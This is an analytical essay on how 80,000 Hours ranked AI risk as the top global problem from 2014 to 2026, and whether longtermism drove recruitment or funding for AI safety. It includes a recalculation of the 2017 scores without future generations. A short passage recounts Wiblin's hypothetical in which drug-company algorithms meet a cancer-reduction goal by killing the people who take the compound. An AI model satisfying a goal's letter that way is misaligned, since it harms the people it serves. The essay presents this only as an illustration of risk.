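# 80,000 Hours' problem rankings and the longtermist route into AI safety careers

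## 80,000 Hours, longtermism and the two claims to be compared

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice to people who want to enter them. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from artificial intelligence (AI) as the world's most pressing problem. For years it explained that ranking largely through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. University student groups taught much the same argument, and some people who heard it went on to work in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm.

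It is less clear how much the longtermist argument had to do with those careers. One reading of the history is that longtermism mattered a good deal in drawing people into the field, but much less as a reason funders relied on when paying for it. Testing that reading requires knowing what 80,000 Hours does, how the argument works, and what "mattered" could mean for recruitment and for funding.

### The organisation and its surroundings

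Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and did not know what to do with their careers. They presented their early ideas in a lecture that February. According to 80,000 Hours, several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, and several asked them to start an organisation. They hired a full-time team the next year. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

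80,000 Hours publishes a career guide and a series of problem profiles, articles that each assess one global problem as a career focus. It also makes a podcast and videos, runs a job board, and offers one-to-one advice. By its own count, it had reached more than 10 million readers and advised over 7,500 people by early 2026. In early 2025 it shifted most of its effort to AI.

80,000 Hours considers itself part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and acts on them. Its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, which is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. When 80,000 Hours left its parent group in 2025 and set up its own board, one of the new members was an Open Philanthropy employee who had earlier managed 80,000 Hours' advising. Because of these ties, agreement between the two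 organizations about what worked is not independent confirmation.

The student groups are separate bodies with their own organisers, to whom the Centre for Effective Altruism offers guidance and support in *Start an Effective Altruism Student Group*. UChicago EA, the group at the University of Chicago, is a fair example. It offers an introductory fellowship on the movement's core ideas, followed by discussions over weekly meals, reading groups and career workshops. Group members often went on to 80,000 Hours. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, a thread on the movement's online forum, one organiser described its advising as the "go to" recommendation for members, whatever cause interested them. The organiser asked whether to stop recommending it now that 80,000 Hours had shifted to AI. Its head of advising, a former student organiser, answered that the team would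 still talk to people interested in its other top problems but would set a higher bar for them.

A student could therefore hear about longtermism in a discussion group, read more on the website, book a call and apply for a job from the job board. People in the movement call such a sequence a funnel. A plainer name is "recruitment route", meaning the steps from first hearing of an idea to working on it full time.

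### The longtermist argument

The argument starts from the claim that future people matter morally. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. Most people think the delay does not excuse leaving the glass there. If a delay of a hundred years makes no moral difference, it is hard to say why a delay of a hundred thousand years should.

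About 8 billion people are alive now, and roughly 100 billion have ever lived. The Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million years. At 8 billion people per century, forty quadrillion people (a 4 followed by 16 zeros) would still be to come. The exact figure is unreliable, but the argument needs only a reasonable chance that the future population will be very large.

The third step is that some things people do now predictably affect how those lives go. Many of the doubts concern this step. Most actions have distant effects that nobody can trace, and some philosophers think we are clueless about them. 80,000 Hours replies that preventing extinction avoids the worst of this problem. Someone who diverts an asteroid knows that humanity will have more time, even without knowing what humanity will do with it. In *Longtermism*, MacAskill bases his own short statement of the view on the same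 three ideas.

The fourth step, which connects the argument to careers, is that one of the best ways to help future people is to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Later generations can keep working on poverty and disease only if civilisation survives. This step does not follow from the first three. 80,000 Hours grants that longtermism alone does not settle how best to help the future, and other answers include spreading better values or preventing a dictatorship that could never be overthrown. Focusing on AI requires the further factual claim that AI is among the largest existential risks.

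In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd uses two imaginary nuclear wars to show why extinction gets special weight. One kills 99% of people but civilisation recovers, and the other kills everybody.

A war that killed 7.92 billion of the world's 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive. A war that killed everyone would be about 1% worse on a present-people view, which counts only people alive today. The difference is much larger if future generations count too, because the 80 million survivors would rebuild and have descendants. On the forty quadrillion figure, extinction would prevent about five million future lives for every person now alive. Dividing that figure by a million, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out anyway or for doubts about the first step, still leaves forty billion lives, five times the present population.

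The example assumes that civilisation recovers from the smaller war. If it might not, the smaller war also puts future generations at risk, and the difference between the two wars shrinks. Even so, someone who counts only the living will see little difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone, while a longtermist will put great effort into preventing the second.

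Extinction can also matter to people who are not longtermists. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-guide chapter that also contains Todd's example, values a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that could kill everyone at about 80 million lives, without counting future generations. The chapter thus contains two arguments for the same work, and either can persuade a reader.

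### A premise, an attraction and a reason to pay

Longtermism can be a premise in a published argument, a person's motive for entering AI safety, or a funder's reason for a decision. People who argue about whether longtermism "matters" to the field often have different roles in mind.

One way to test whether the case for reducing existential risks depends on longtermism is to leave out future generations and see whether the conclusion still holds. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* partly does this. It rates these risks as "plausibly the top priority" when counting only the present generation, but gives the benefit to future generations as the main reason to work on them. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, from the newsletter Slow Boring, goes further. It argues that nobody needs unusual ethics to want to prevent a likely extinction in the near future, and that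 the contentious part is the factual claim that one is likely.

Whether existential risk is a top priority without longtermism depends on how it compares with other problems, because a career or grant spent on one problem can't go to another. Replies to *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a forum essay which holds that it is a top priority, give very different estimates. One commenter, using the more optimistic of their own calculations, put the cost of saving a present person's life by reducing existential risk at about $9,000, enough to save about two people through malaria prevention. Another supposed that $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, would cut the risk by one percentage point, which comes to $325 a life and beats any malaria charity. The figures differ by a factor of nearly thirty, mostly because they assume different values for how much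 a dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. A difference that large can decide the ranking of problems unless future generations count in full, in which case it hardly matters.

Whether an argument attracts people is a matter of psychology, and a weak argument can attract them as well as a strong one. A contributor to the forum discussion *Long termism vs existential risk* treats the two questions separately, and thinks the better introduction depends on the person and the setting. A commenter on the essay about whether to talk about longtermism said, without offering data, that they strongly believed longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the influential technical contributors to AI safety. The essay's writer, also without offering data, agreed that it had motivated many people, but estimated a 10% to 40% chance that it had also put off useful people who were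 less drawn to philosophy.

Reasons other than longtermism can also draw people into AI safety. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, was sceptical of longtermism when 80,000 Hours helped him into the field. In the organisation's newest appeal, *It's still up to us in 2027*, published on 30 November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez asks people to switch careers because humanity could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months.

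Funders' reasons are harder to observe. In the same exchange, the essay's writer accepted that longtermism clearly affects how Open Philanthropy weighs existential risks against other global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which threaten worldwide harm from which humanity might recover. Yet Claire Zabel, who led that funder's programme for growing the longtermist community, argued in *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) that longtermism is "not a crux" for this work. She offered this as her own hypothesis, not her employer's position. Later that year, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) noted that her team had dropped "Longtermism" from its name and become "GCR Capacity Building". Capacity building is funders' term for increasing the number and skill of people in a field. The change may reflect new reasons for making grants, or only a new way of describing the old ones.

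One idea can play all of these roles, even for one person. A student might read the longtermist case on a website, find it convincing, take a job at a foundation and then recommend a grant to the people who run the website. Longtermism would be the premise of the article, what drew the student in and the reason for the grant. Anyone adding up its effects on recruitment and on funding would count that student under both.

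### The recruitment claim and the funding claim

The recruitment claim is that longtermist arguments brought a substantial number of people into AI safety who would otherwise have joined much later or not at all. The funding claim is that funders relied on longtermism when funding AI safety, and would have made noticeably different grants without it. Both are counterfactual claims, since they depend on what would have happened without longtermism.

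The strongest evidence for the recruitment claim would be people who accepted longtermism first, came to worry about AI because of it, and changed their plans as a result. A fall in the number of recruits after recruiters dropped the argument would also support the claim, other things being equal. People who entered the field out of fear for their own families, or because the technical problems interested them, would count against it, as would a programme that never mentions future generations and recruits the same sort of people just as well. A high share of longtermists among those now in the field is weaker evidence than it looks, since newcomers pick up the views of the people they work with.

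Evidence for the funding claim would include grant documents in which the lives of future people are the deciding reason, or estimates in which a grant stops being worthwhile once those lives are left out. The claim would be weaker if a funder justified the same grants by the danger to people alive today, or gave up the longtermist premise and kept funding the same work. Funders also write for an audience, so they may leave out a reason they hold or include one their decision didn't depend on.

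The two claims have no common unit, since one is about people and the other is about money. It makes sense to compare them by proportion, using the share of people and the share of grants that would be missing without longtermism. Even if the recruitment claim is true, the claim that longtermism affected recruitment more than funding could still be false, because it may have influenced funders just as much.

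No single kind of evidence settles this question. The published rankings record which reasons 80,000 Hours gave and when, but not who believed them. Recalculating a ranking without future generations tests whether it depended on the longtermist premise. Teaching materials show what students were told. Surveys give more direct evidence of motive, but they rely on memory and on whoever chose to answer. An organisation's counts of the careers it changed have the same limits. Individual career histories can establish the order of events, but only for one person at a time. Experiments that give different messages to different groups allow a proper comparison, but what someone thinks after reading a message is weak evidence of whether they will change career. Funders' papers give the reasons that funders were willing to write down.

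## What the published problem rankings said, 2014 to 2026

### One risk among several in 2014

AI had no entry of its own in 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (January 2014), a list of eleven causes. The organisation described the list as informed guesses and asked readers not to make too much of the order. It scored each cause for importance, tractability (how far extra effort would get) and uncrowdedness (how little others were doing), which later became scale, solvability and neglectedness. Research into which causes matter most came joint first with promoting effective altruism. Global catastrophic risks came third, with 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness.

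That third entry covered asteroids, pandemics, nuclear weapons and natural disasters. 80,000 Hours added an "unusual view we take seriously", that some of the largest risks would come from technologies that might emerge this century. Its examples were synthetic biology, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost all intellectual work.

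In 2014, the two causes ranked above catastrophic risks were both ways of helping with other causes, either by choosing among them or by finding people to work on them. Without those two, catastrophic risks would have ranked first. Over the next two years, AI got its own entry and overtook both.

80,000 Hours was using longtermist reasoning a few years before the word "longtermism" existed. It rated catastrophic risks as highly important because they endanger society's long-term future as well as doing huge damage. It thought the field was uncrowded partly because people undervalue the interests of later generations. It marked global health down on importance partly because its staff knew very little about whether working on it was a good way to improve the long run. They named a similar doubt as the main disadvantage of working on factory farming.

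80,000 Hours also told readers how the order might change if they disagreed. For someone who gave future generations less weight, the top five might be, in order, promoting effective altruism, factory farming, global health, prioritisation research and immigration reform, with no place for catastrophic risks. So by the organisation's own account, the high rank of the category that contained AI in 2014 depended on giving a good deal of weight to future generations.

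The article also sketches eight alternative orders for readers with different views. Catastrophic risks appear near the top of only two, and they drop out for readers who dislike risk, doubt that untested projects work, or suspect the future will be bad. The staff produced these orders by applying their framework "intuitively", as they put it, and discussing the results with colleagues, rather than by calculation.

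*The four big challenges*, an undated and probably older 80,000 Hours page, lists ending extreme global poverty first. But it shows the causes with the most support among the organisation's followers, so it is a poor guide to what the staff rated highest.

### AI moves to the top

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. A month later 80,000 Hours gave AI its own problem profile. The short announcement, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), carried a picture of AlphaGo. It said that many experts saw a significant chance of machines surpassing human abilities this century, and that such machines could cause catastrophe through accident or misuse. Yet the world was spending well under $10 million a year on the problem. The announcement made no appeal to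 future generations.

AI also took first place in the ranking during 2016. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that it had written nine new problem profiles and rated every area on a "newly developed quantitative framework". *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, an entry in Effective Altruism Concepts, an online guide to the movement's ideas, records the results for ten areas. In 2014 a score of 4 had meant only "higher than a 3", but the new scores expressed how much more good extra work on one problem would do than extra work on another, with every two points standing for a factor of ten. AI was rated more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which came last, a gap of more than six points.

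Only three areas were in the "recommended" tier: AI, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research. Readers who disagreed with the assumptions could vary the inputs in a quiz.

In 80,000 Hours' current career guide, Todd explains the choice about ten years after the event. He writes that the staff were looking for the next change as large as the Industrial Revolution, one that would shape "the lives of all future generations". They chose AI because a neural network had mastered Go much faster than expected and many AI researchers had begun to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. Both are reasons to think that powerful AI is possible and might come fairly soon. Todd mentions future generations only to explain why so large a change would matter. This is a founder's recollection, though, and people tend to remember their past reasoning as tidier than it was.

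Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote the 2017 version of the AI profile, which the website American Security Today reposted. The profile relies on the same two kinds of evidence. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional Go player for the first time. Five months later it won four games out of five against one of the world's top players, and some months later it won 60 in a row against the best. Some experts had expected Go to hold out for at least another decade.

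For the forecasts, Wiblin cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. More than half of those who answered gave at least even odds that a machine would do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2050, and a better than 10% chance that one would by 2024. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts believe.

Wiblin then used an invented drug company to explain why such machines might be dangerous. The company's algorithms have the goal of reducing cancer, and they find a compound that works very well in trials. Years later, after most people have taken it, the compound turns toxic and kills them. This meets the goal exactly as it was set, because people who die early do not get cancer. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%. Fewer than 100 people were working on the problem,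 and he expected spending of about $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million two years before.

He admitted that the idea sounds weird and that the staff were sceptical when they first came across it in 2009. He told readers who were still unsure that nobody waits to be certain of a fire before buying insurance.

No step in the profile's case, from the summary to the replies to objections, concerns how many people will live in the future or how much they count. The stakes are "the fate of humanity", which could mean the people alive now or everyone who might ever live. The profile's numerical scores can still include future people, even when the prose never mentions them, because they include a rating for scale.

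### Future generations become the measure of scale

Those scores followed the 80,000 Hours article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Wiblin wrote to help readers choose between problems such as health in poor countries and solar energy research. According to 80,000 Hours' archive page *World problems*, the framework first came out in April 2016 and was last updated in October 2019. In early 2017, 80,000 Hours announced a rewrite that redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would be expected to solve, which might be 10% or more for a problem where progress is easy and 1% for a hard one.

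The framework defines scale in terms of wellbeing, broadly understood. But it came to include a sentence in which the organisation says it takes a longtermist perspective in practice. Assessing scale therefore "comes down to working out which issues have the greatest significance for future generations". Readers with other values could use their own definition. The sentence about longtermism can't have been in the 2016 original in that form, since the word "longtermist" only came into use around 2017.

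Once the framework measured a problem's scale by its effects on future generations, writers no longer had to argue in an article on AI that those generations mattered. They could explain how a catastrophe might happen and estimate how likely it was, because the reason AI outranked malaria was already in the framework. Someone who read only the AI profile might never see the premise that most affected the comparison. The same premise applied to every other problem on the site, including those it moved down the rankings.

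80,000 Hours published the first version of its article "What are the most pressing world problems?" in August 2018, according to its archive page *Prioritisation frameworks*. By mid-2020 the organisation was openly making its case for AI work in terms of the long-term future. Introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, 80,000 Hours (2020) wrote that shaping AI well may be one of the best ways to have a lasting effect on the long-term future. It added that such arguments had motivated millions of dollars in philanthropic spending and "lots of career changes". It made this causal claim in passing and without figures. It also treated the case that AI is dangerous and the case for caring about the far future as a single argument, though either could have motivated people without the other. Garfinkel wanted the field to keep growing but thought that its classic arguments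 had received too little scrutiny.

The most openly longtermist of these documents is 80,000 Hours' 2022 *Starter guide*, a set of sixteen articles meant to be read over a weekend. Its second part, "Foundations", opens with a definition of social impact, followed directly by an article on longtermism. The guide defines having a social impact as promoting "total expected wellbeing — considered impartially, over the long term". In explaining impartiality, it says that because so many people could live in the future, "the main focus of efforts to do good" should be to leave them the best possible world.

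Global problems come only in the third part, which begins with why the choice of problem matters and then makes the case for reducing existential risks. By then, a reader who had accepted the definition had also accepted most of the longtermist argument. The introduction also takes a longtermist view of AI. It cites a survey in which researchers gave about even odds that AI would surpass people at most jobs by around 2060, and a 5% chance that the outcome would then be "extremely bad". 80,000 Hours concluded from this that research on keeping AI aligned with human values could be crucial "from a long-term perspective".

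In August 2022, 80,000 Hours replaced the AI profile with its longest so far, written by Benjamin Hilton for readers who knew the website but were otherwise new to effective altruism. Hilton guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years was around 10%, while noting that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. In 2020 the world had spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI. Hilton estimated that around 300 people were working on them directly, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to about 1,500.

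The field now had several times as much money and at least three times as many people as in Wiblin's figures. Under the organisation's own framework, that should make each extra person less valuable. But the risk estimate had moved to the top of Wiblin's range, even though Wiblin had meant a "serious catastrophe" and Hilton used a stricter definition, extinction or something equally permanent and severe. On scale, Hilton called AI a bigger threat to "humanity's long-term flourishing" than any other issue the organisation knew of.

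He could have used his own figures to make the case without relying on the long-term future. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 10% chance of it would mean 800 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion. The true number for people alive today would be lower, because many of them will die of other causes before the century is out and a catastrophe need not kill everyone, but it would still be enormous. 80,000 Hours chose instead in 2022 to state the scale of the problem in terms of the long-term future.

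### How 80,000 Hours decides the order

80,000 Hours dropped the numerical scores at some point after 2017. Arden Koehler, then the website's director, explained why in an undated reply to a question on the movement's forum. The staff had come to feel that the rough calculations behind the scores were not "actually driving our views". The scores also looked more precise than they were.

Once the scores were gone, Koehler was the "point person" who settled the list. She asked staff and outside advisers for their own rankings, read the answers and followed the internal discussions, but used no vote or formula. She expected her own views to have "an outsized influence", though she tried to produce a list that the whole organisation could stand behind. She also started from the previous list and adjusted it, so it still reflected the judgements of earlier staff such as Todd and Wiblin. The organisation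 had two research staff at the time. The order usually changed because of a survey, feedback or an event in the world, without anyone first rewriting the article on that problem.

80,000 Hours does not publish those surveys. The advisers include specialists in each field and generalists "who share our values". One commenter pointed out that the six advisers named on the website all had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that there were many others the site did not list. In her experience, it was harder to find people with enough expertise who were willing to help than people with the right values.

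According to its 2026 list page, 80,000 Hours draws mainly on researchers and advisers in effective altruism, AI and existential risk, "such as Coefficient Giving and Forethought". Forethought is a research group that MacAskill set up. A careers charity would be expected to consult such people, but 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, its biggest funder, share a belief in longtermism, and either could have influenced the other.

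Koehler's account is also a reason to be careful about inferring motives from these documents. For years 80,000 Hours published scores that, by her report, did not drive its views. The scores were honest attempts to apply a framework, but anyone who took them as a record of why the staff put AI first would have been at least partly wrong. Changes in wording are no better as evidence that the staff changed their minds.

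In the same thread, Koehler wrote that an issue's power to affect the long-run future is "a key way" in which it can be extremely pressing. A university teacher asked about criticism from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that longtermists overstate the value of reducing existential risk because the huge benefits appear only if humanity survives this century and then stays safe for a very long time.

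If humanity gets through this century but then faces a 10% risk of extinction in each later one, it would last about nine more centuries on average. At 8 billion people a century, that is 72 billion future lives, far fewer than the forty quadrillion that the longtermist argument usually starts from.

Koehler said the staff had discussed Thorstad's argument. She thought it implied that reducing existential risk was probably not of "astronomical" value but could still be very valuable. So asking "does this reduce existential risk?" could not fully replace asking whether something is a top priority. This longtermism is more moderate than the *Starter guide*'s and leaves more room for other reasons.

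One commenter suggested that 80,000 Hours publish several rankings, each for a different aim, but it kept a single list. The commenter expected farmed animals to rank first for improving welfare over the next few decades, and AI to rank first for reducing the risk of extinction this century. Separate lists would have let readers see how much AI's position depended on the choice of aim, as the 2014 article roughly had.

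### AGI and the new strategy

In April 2025 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. AI had already been first in the ranking for nine years, so the order stayed the same, but the organisation would now do more about its top problem. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives reasons that are almost all about timing. AGI might arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it, so people could still influence these rules, and 80,000 Hours could help more people do so.

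This post mentions future generations only briefly. It describes the organisation's goal as doing the most good for others "over the long term", and later includes concern for future generations among "the more niche ideas" that remain useful, for example in thinking about what might follow if AI sets off explosive progress. 80,000 Hours called the shift a response to a changing world and said it was "not at all" a change in values. That is quite believable, since someone can hold the same values for ten years and still argue from urgency once the danger looks close.

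Until January 2026 the post referred to AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade" and said in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than half of the probability. If the case for prioritizing AI rested entirely on urgency, a later date should weaken it at least a little. 80,000 Hours kept the same strategy, and Rodriguez's appeal of November 2026 was even more urgent.

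In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised the list to match. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* describes a new entry near the top on AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take power and keep it. Until then, the AI profile had mostly been about systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The staff removed building effective altruism, global priorities research and better institutional decision-making from the list because they found it hard to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves. The first two are roughly the causes that had shared first place in 2014. The staff also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict.

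The new entry is harder to place on either side of the argument. A dictatorship that uses AI to seize a country would harm people alive now, so people can oppose it without accepting longtermism. But 80,000 Hours also stresses that whoever controls the technology might keep their power permanently, and that permanence matters far more to someone who counts future generations.

Under this strategy, 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on them will become dated. It still holds, for instance, that a person can often do more good working on factory farming than on global health. But if new research made the case for some unrelated problem much stronger, the staff would now be less likely to notice, which makes AI's first place harder to overturn for reasons mostly unrelated to the strength of the case for it.

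### The case for AI in 2026

The military-affairs site Small Wars Journal (2026) copied the list on 22 January 2026. Power-seeking AI systems came first, followed by extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics and a group of "emerging challenges". The rest were great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change, in that order. Most of the emerging challenges also concern AI, including the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human control. Global health had fallen from sixth of eleven causes in 2014 to eighth of nine.

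Below the list, 80,000 Hours names the beliefs that it thinks matter most to the order and are most open to dispute:

- AGI is likely to transform the world, with effects that might last a very long time, and could arrive very soon.
- Existential and catastrophic risks deserve priority because of their extreme scale.
- All future generations matter, and some of today's problems can affect people far into the future.
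- Work can be worth doing even when it is very uncertain whether it will achieve anything.

The third belief is the longtermist one, which the page presents as a supporting reason that "further increases" the importance of reducing existential risk. The first two beliefs would make much of the case without it. By contrast, the framework's longtermist version had measured scale by significance for future generations.

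80,000 Hours also says that if its staff rejected all four of these beliefs, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If they also gave no weight to animals' interests, global health might come first. If they set aside only future generations and animals, but still believed that AGI would be transformative and arrive "as soon as 2030", AI and pandemics would "plausibly still be our top issues" because of the danger to people alive today.

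In 2014, 80,000 Hours expected a reader who gave future generations less weight to drop catastrophic risks from the top five. In 2026, it expects AI to stay at or near the top even for a reader who gives future generations no weight. The change came mainly from its view of the facts, especially how soon AGI might arrive. The comparison is imperfect because the 2014 claim concerned a broad category in which AI was only one example. 80,000 Hours also offers no calculation for the 2026 claim, and its use of "plausibly" suggests that the claim is a judgement, like the rest of the list.

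The page's imagined reader also ignores animals as well as future people. 80,000 Hours considers the trillions of farmed animals a large and present problem, but the page does not identify the top priority for someone who counts living animals but not future generations. The imagined reader also expects AGI as soon as 2030. 80,000 Hours still finds that date plausible but no longer thinks it the most likely, and the page does not cover someone who expects AGI in 2045.

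Zershaaneh Qureshi, a writer at 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest recent statement of the case in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026). Qureshi argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, which could transform society as deeply as farming or industry did. This could happen very fast, especially once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Qureshi argues that such rapid change would bring several grave dangers at once, some of them existential, and that people can do something about these dangers but too few are trying. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AGI, about as many as a single American conservation charity employs.

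None of the five steps is a claim about the number of future people or how much they matter. The steps do use the idea of existential risk, which weighs more with longtermists than with others, but a reader can follow them without ever having thought about the distant future. The argument depends heavily on fast progress. Qureshi concedes that if progress is slow, the risks are probably lower and the choice between AI and problems such as factory farming is harder. Even so, she thinks a 10% chance of a fast transformation is enough reason to prepare for one.

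Qureshi accepts that readers who most want to prevent the death and suffering happening now would probably focus on factory farming or wild animal suffering. So even in 2026, in an article with no longtermist premise, 80,000 Hours did not claim that concern for the present always leads to prioritising AI.

The website's menu has changed in the same direction. In 2022, 80,000 Hours presented longtermism as a foundation, followed by the case for reducing existential risks as a consequence. In June 2026, the menu's key topics under "Foundations" included "Why prioritise existential risks" but not longtermism.

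This is only weak evidence of a change in view, because the menu is a selection and also leaves out wild animal suffering, which is on the problem list. The list page still links to an article on how much weight the organisation gives to future generations, and offers new newsletter subscribers a free copy of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Longtermism has become less prominent on the site, but 80,000 Hours has neither withdrawn it nor argued against it.

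Todd's chapter in the new career guide builds its main argument by retelling how 80,000 Hours staff moved from global poverty to factory farming, then to future generations, and then to existential risks. Todd then compares these risks. He expects climate change to do enormous damage but finds nothing in the main scientific assessment to suggest that it would end civilisation. He writes that an engineered pandemic could kill more than 90% of people and gets far less money than climate change. He discusses AI last, as the possible cause of the next great transition.

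In the chapter, Todd turns from today's suffering to existential risks because of future generations. Without this step, the chapter would still contain an argument for working on AI, because Todd separately values the present lives at stake, but the path he describes would be missing a middle step.

A newcomer in 2026 could therefore be introduced to AI as a priority through either argument. Qureshi's article bases its case on the speed of the technology, while Todd's chapter discusses a million future generations before it turns to AI. Many people will have read both, or skimmed one and listened to a podcast, and the pages don't show which argument, if any, persuaded them.

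## Recalculating the 2017 ranking without future generations

80,000 Hours gave no calculation for its 2026 view that AI would plausibly stay near the top for readers who care only about people alive today. But one can be made from its 2017 scores for AI, which it published with the tables it used to produce them.

### How the scores worked

80,000 Hours wanted to estimate how much good one more person or dollar would do on a given problem. That is hard to judge directly, so its staff split it into three parts that multiply together:

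good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more dollar increases the existing budget, so it is higher when the budget is smaller.

Suppose the world loses a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to a disease each year, where one QALY is a year in full health. Charities spend $10 million a year on the disease, and doubling that spending would solve 1% of the problem. The extra $10 million would save 10,000 QALYs, or one for every $1,000.

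Problems differ enormously on these measures. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming. The staff therefore used a logarithmic scale, on which two points represent a factor of ten. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so a problem's three scores are added to get its total.

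To score scale, the staff needed an exchange rate between very different kinds of benefit. These are the main rows of their table, leaving out two columns on economic growth and the incomes of the poor:

| Scale score | Cut in extinction risk | QALYs saved each year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | none given | End the risk of nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | End extreme poverty |
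| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | Cure cancer |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | Raise aid by a third and give it out as cash |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | End land-use restrictions in big US cities |

The percentages are percentage points of risk. 80,000 Hours called the trade-offs between columns extremely uncertain and admitted that it had not fully explained its reasons for them.

The other two tables are simpler. A problem scored 8 for neglectedness if it received $10 million a year, 6 for $100 million and 4 for $1 billion. It scored 6 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, 4 for 1% and 2 for 0.1%.

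Wiblin gave AI these scores in the 2017 profile:

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 | Doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk |
| Total | 27 | |

The score of 15 is halfway between the scores for 1% and 10%, which means a risk of about 3% on a logarithmic scale. On these numbers, doubling the field would cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points. With around 100 people in the field, each extra person would contribute a hundredth of that reduction. If the catastrophe killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, one person's work for a year would save more than 20,000 lives on average. This figure is so surprisingly high that it is a good reason to follow 80,000 Hours' advice to use the scores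 only to compare problems and ignore the absolute numbers.

### Counting only people alive today

The calculation below uses 80,000 Hours' tables to recalculate AI's 27 points on a present-people view. 80,000 Hours did not make this calculation itself.

80,000 Hours' table gives 14 points to cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 had 40 years left on average, they would lose 300 billion years of life to extinction. The cut would save 1% of that, or 3 billion years, once. 80,000 Hours equated the cut with saving a billion QALYs every year, which comes to 30 billion over 30 years. If only people alive in 2017 count, the cut is therefore worth a tenth as much as in the table, and AI's score falls by two points.

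Two points is not much, considering how many future people longtermists have in mind. Forty quadrillion people living 70 years each would live nearly a million times as many years as the table implies for preventing extinction outright. So the 2017 scores gave future generations far less weight than a straight count would. One likely reason is that the staff meant every column as a rough measure of long-run benefit, and they may have credited better health with some good effects on later generations too.

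The date of the catastrophe also matters on a present-people view, because some people alive today will die of other causes first. Suppose their remaining years are spread evenly from 0 to 80, which gives the average of 40. Fifty years from now, three-eighths of them will still be alive, with an average of 15 years left. Extinction at that point would take an average of about 5.6 years from each person alive today, a seventh of what it would take now. AI's score therefore falls by another 1.7 points. If the catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next hundred years, the score falls by a little over one point instead.

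AI's total falls from 27 to between 23 and 24. The new total is slightly generous to AI, since Wiblin wrote of a "serious catastrophe" and the calculation assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone.

Some people who reject longtermism would reduce the score by less. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, describes a view on which people who will exist whatever anyone does now also matter, and only those whose existence depends on what people do now are left out. On this view, a bomb with a thousand-year timer is bad, although nobody alive today will be alive when it goes off. Someone with this view would still leave out the generations that extinction prevents, but would count everyone who dies in the catastrophe, which removes most of the penalty for a late date.

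### AI against its rivals

Effective Altruism Concepts records AI's 2016 lead over health in developing countries as more than six points. Subtracting the three to four points for future generations leaves a lead of more than two, so AI is still at least ten times as promising. But 80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in differences of four points or more, and treated differences of three or less as closer to a toss-up. Without future generations, AI's lead could fall from the first group into the second.

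The subtraction may be unfair to AI, because health work would also lose points if only people alive today counted. Many of the children a 30-year malaria campaign would save have not been born yet. The 2016 lead and the 2017 scores are also not strictly comparable, because 80,000 Hours changed some of its measures when it redefined solvability.

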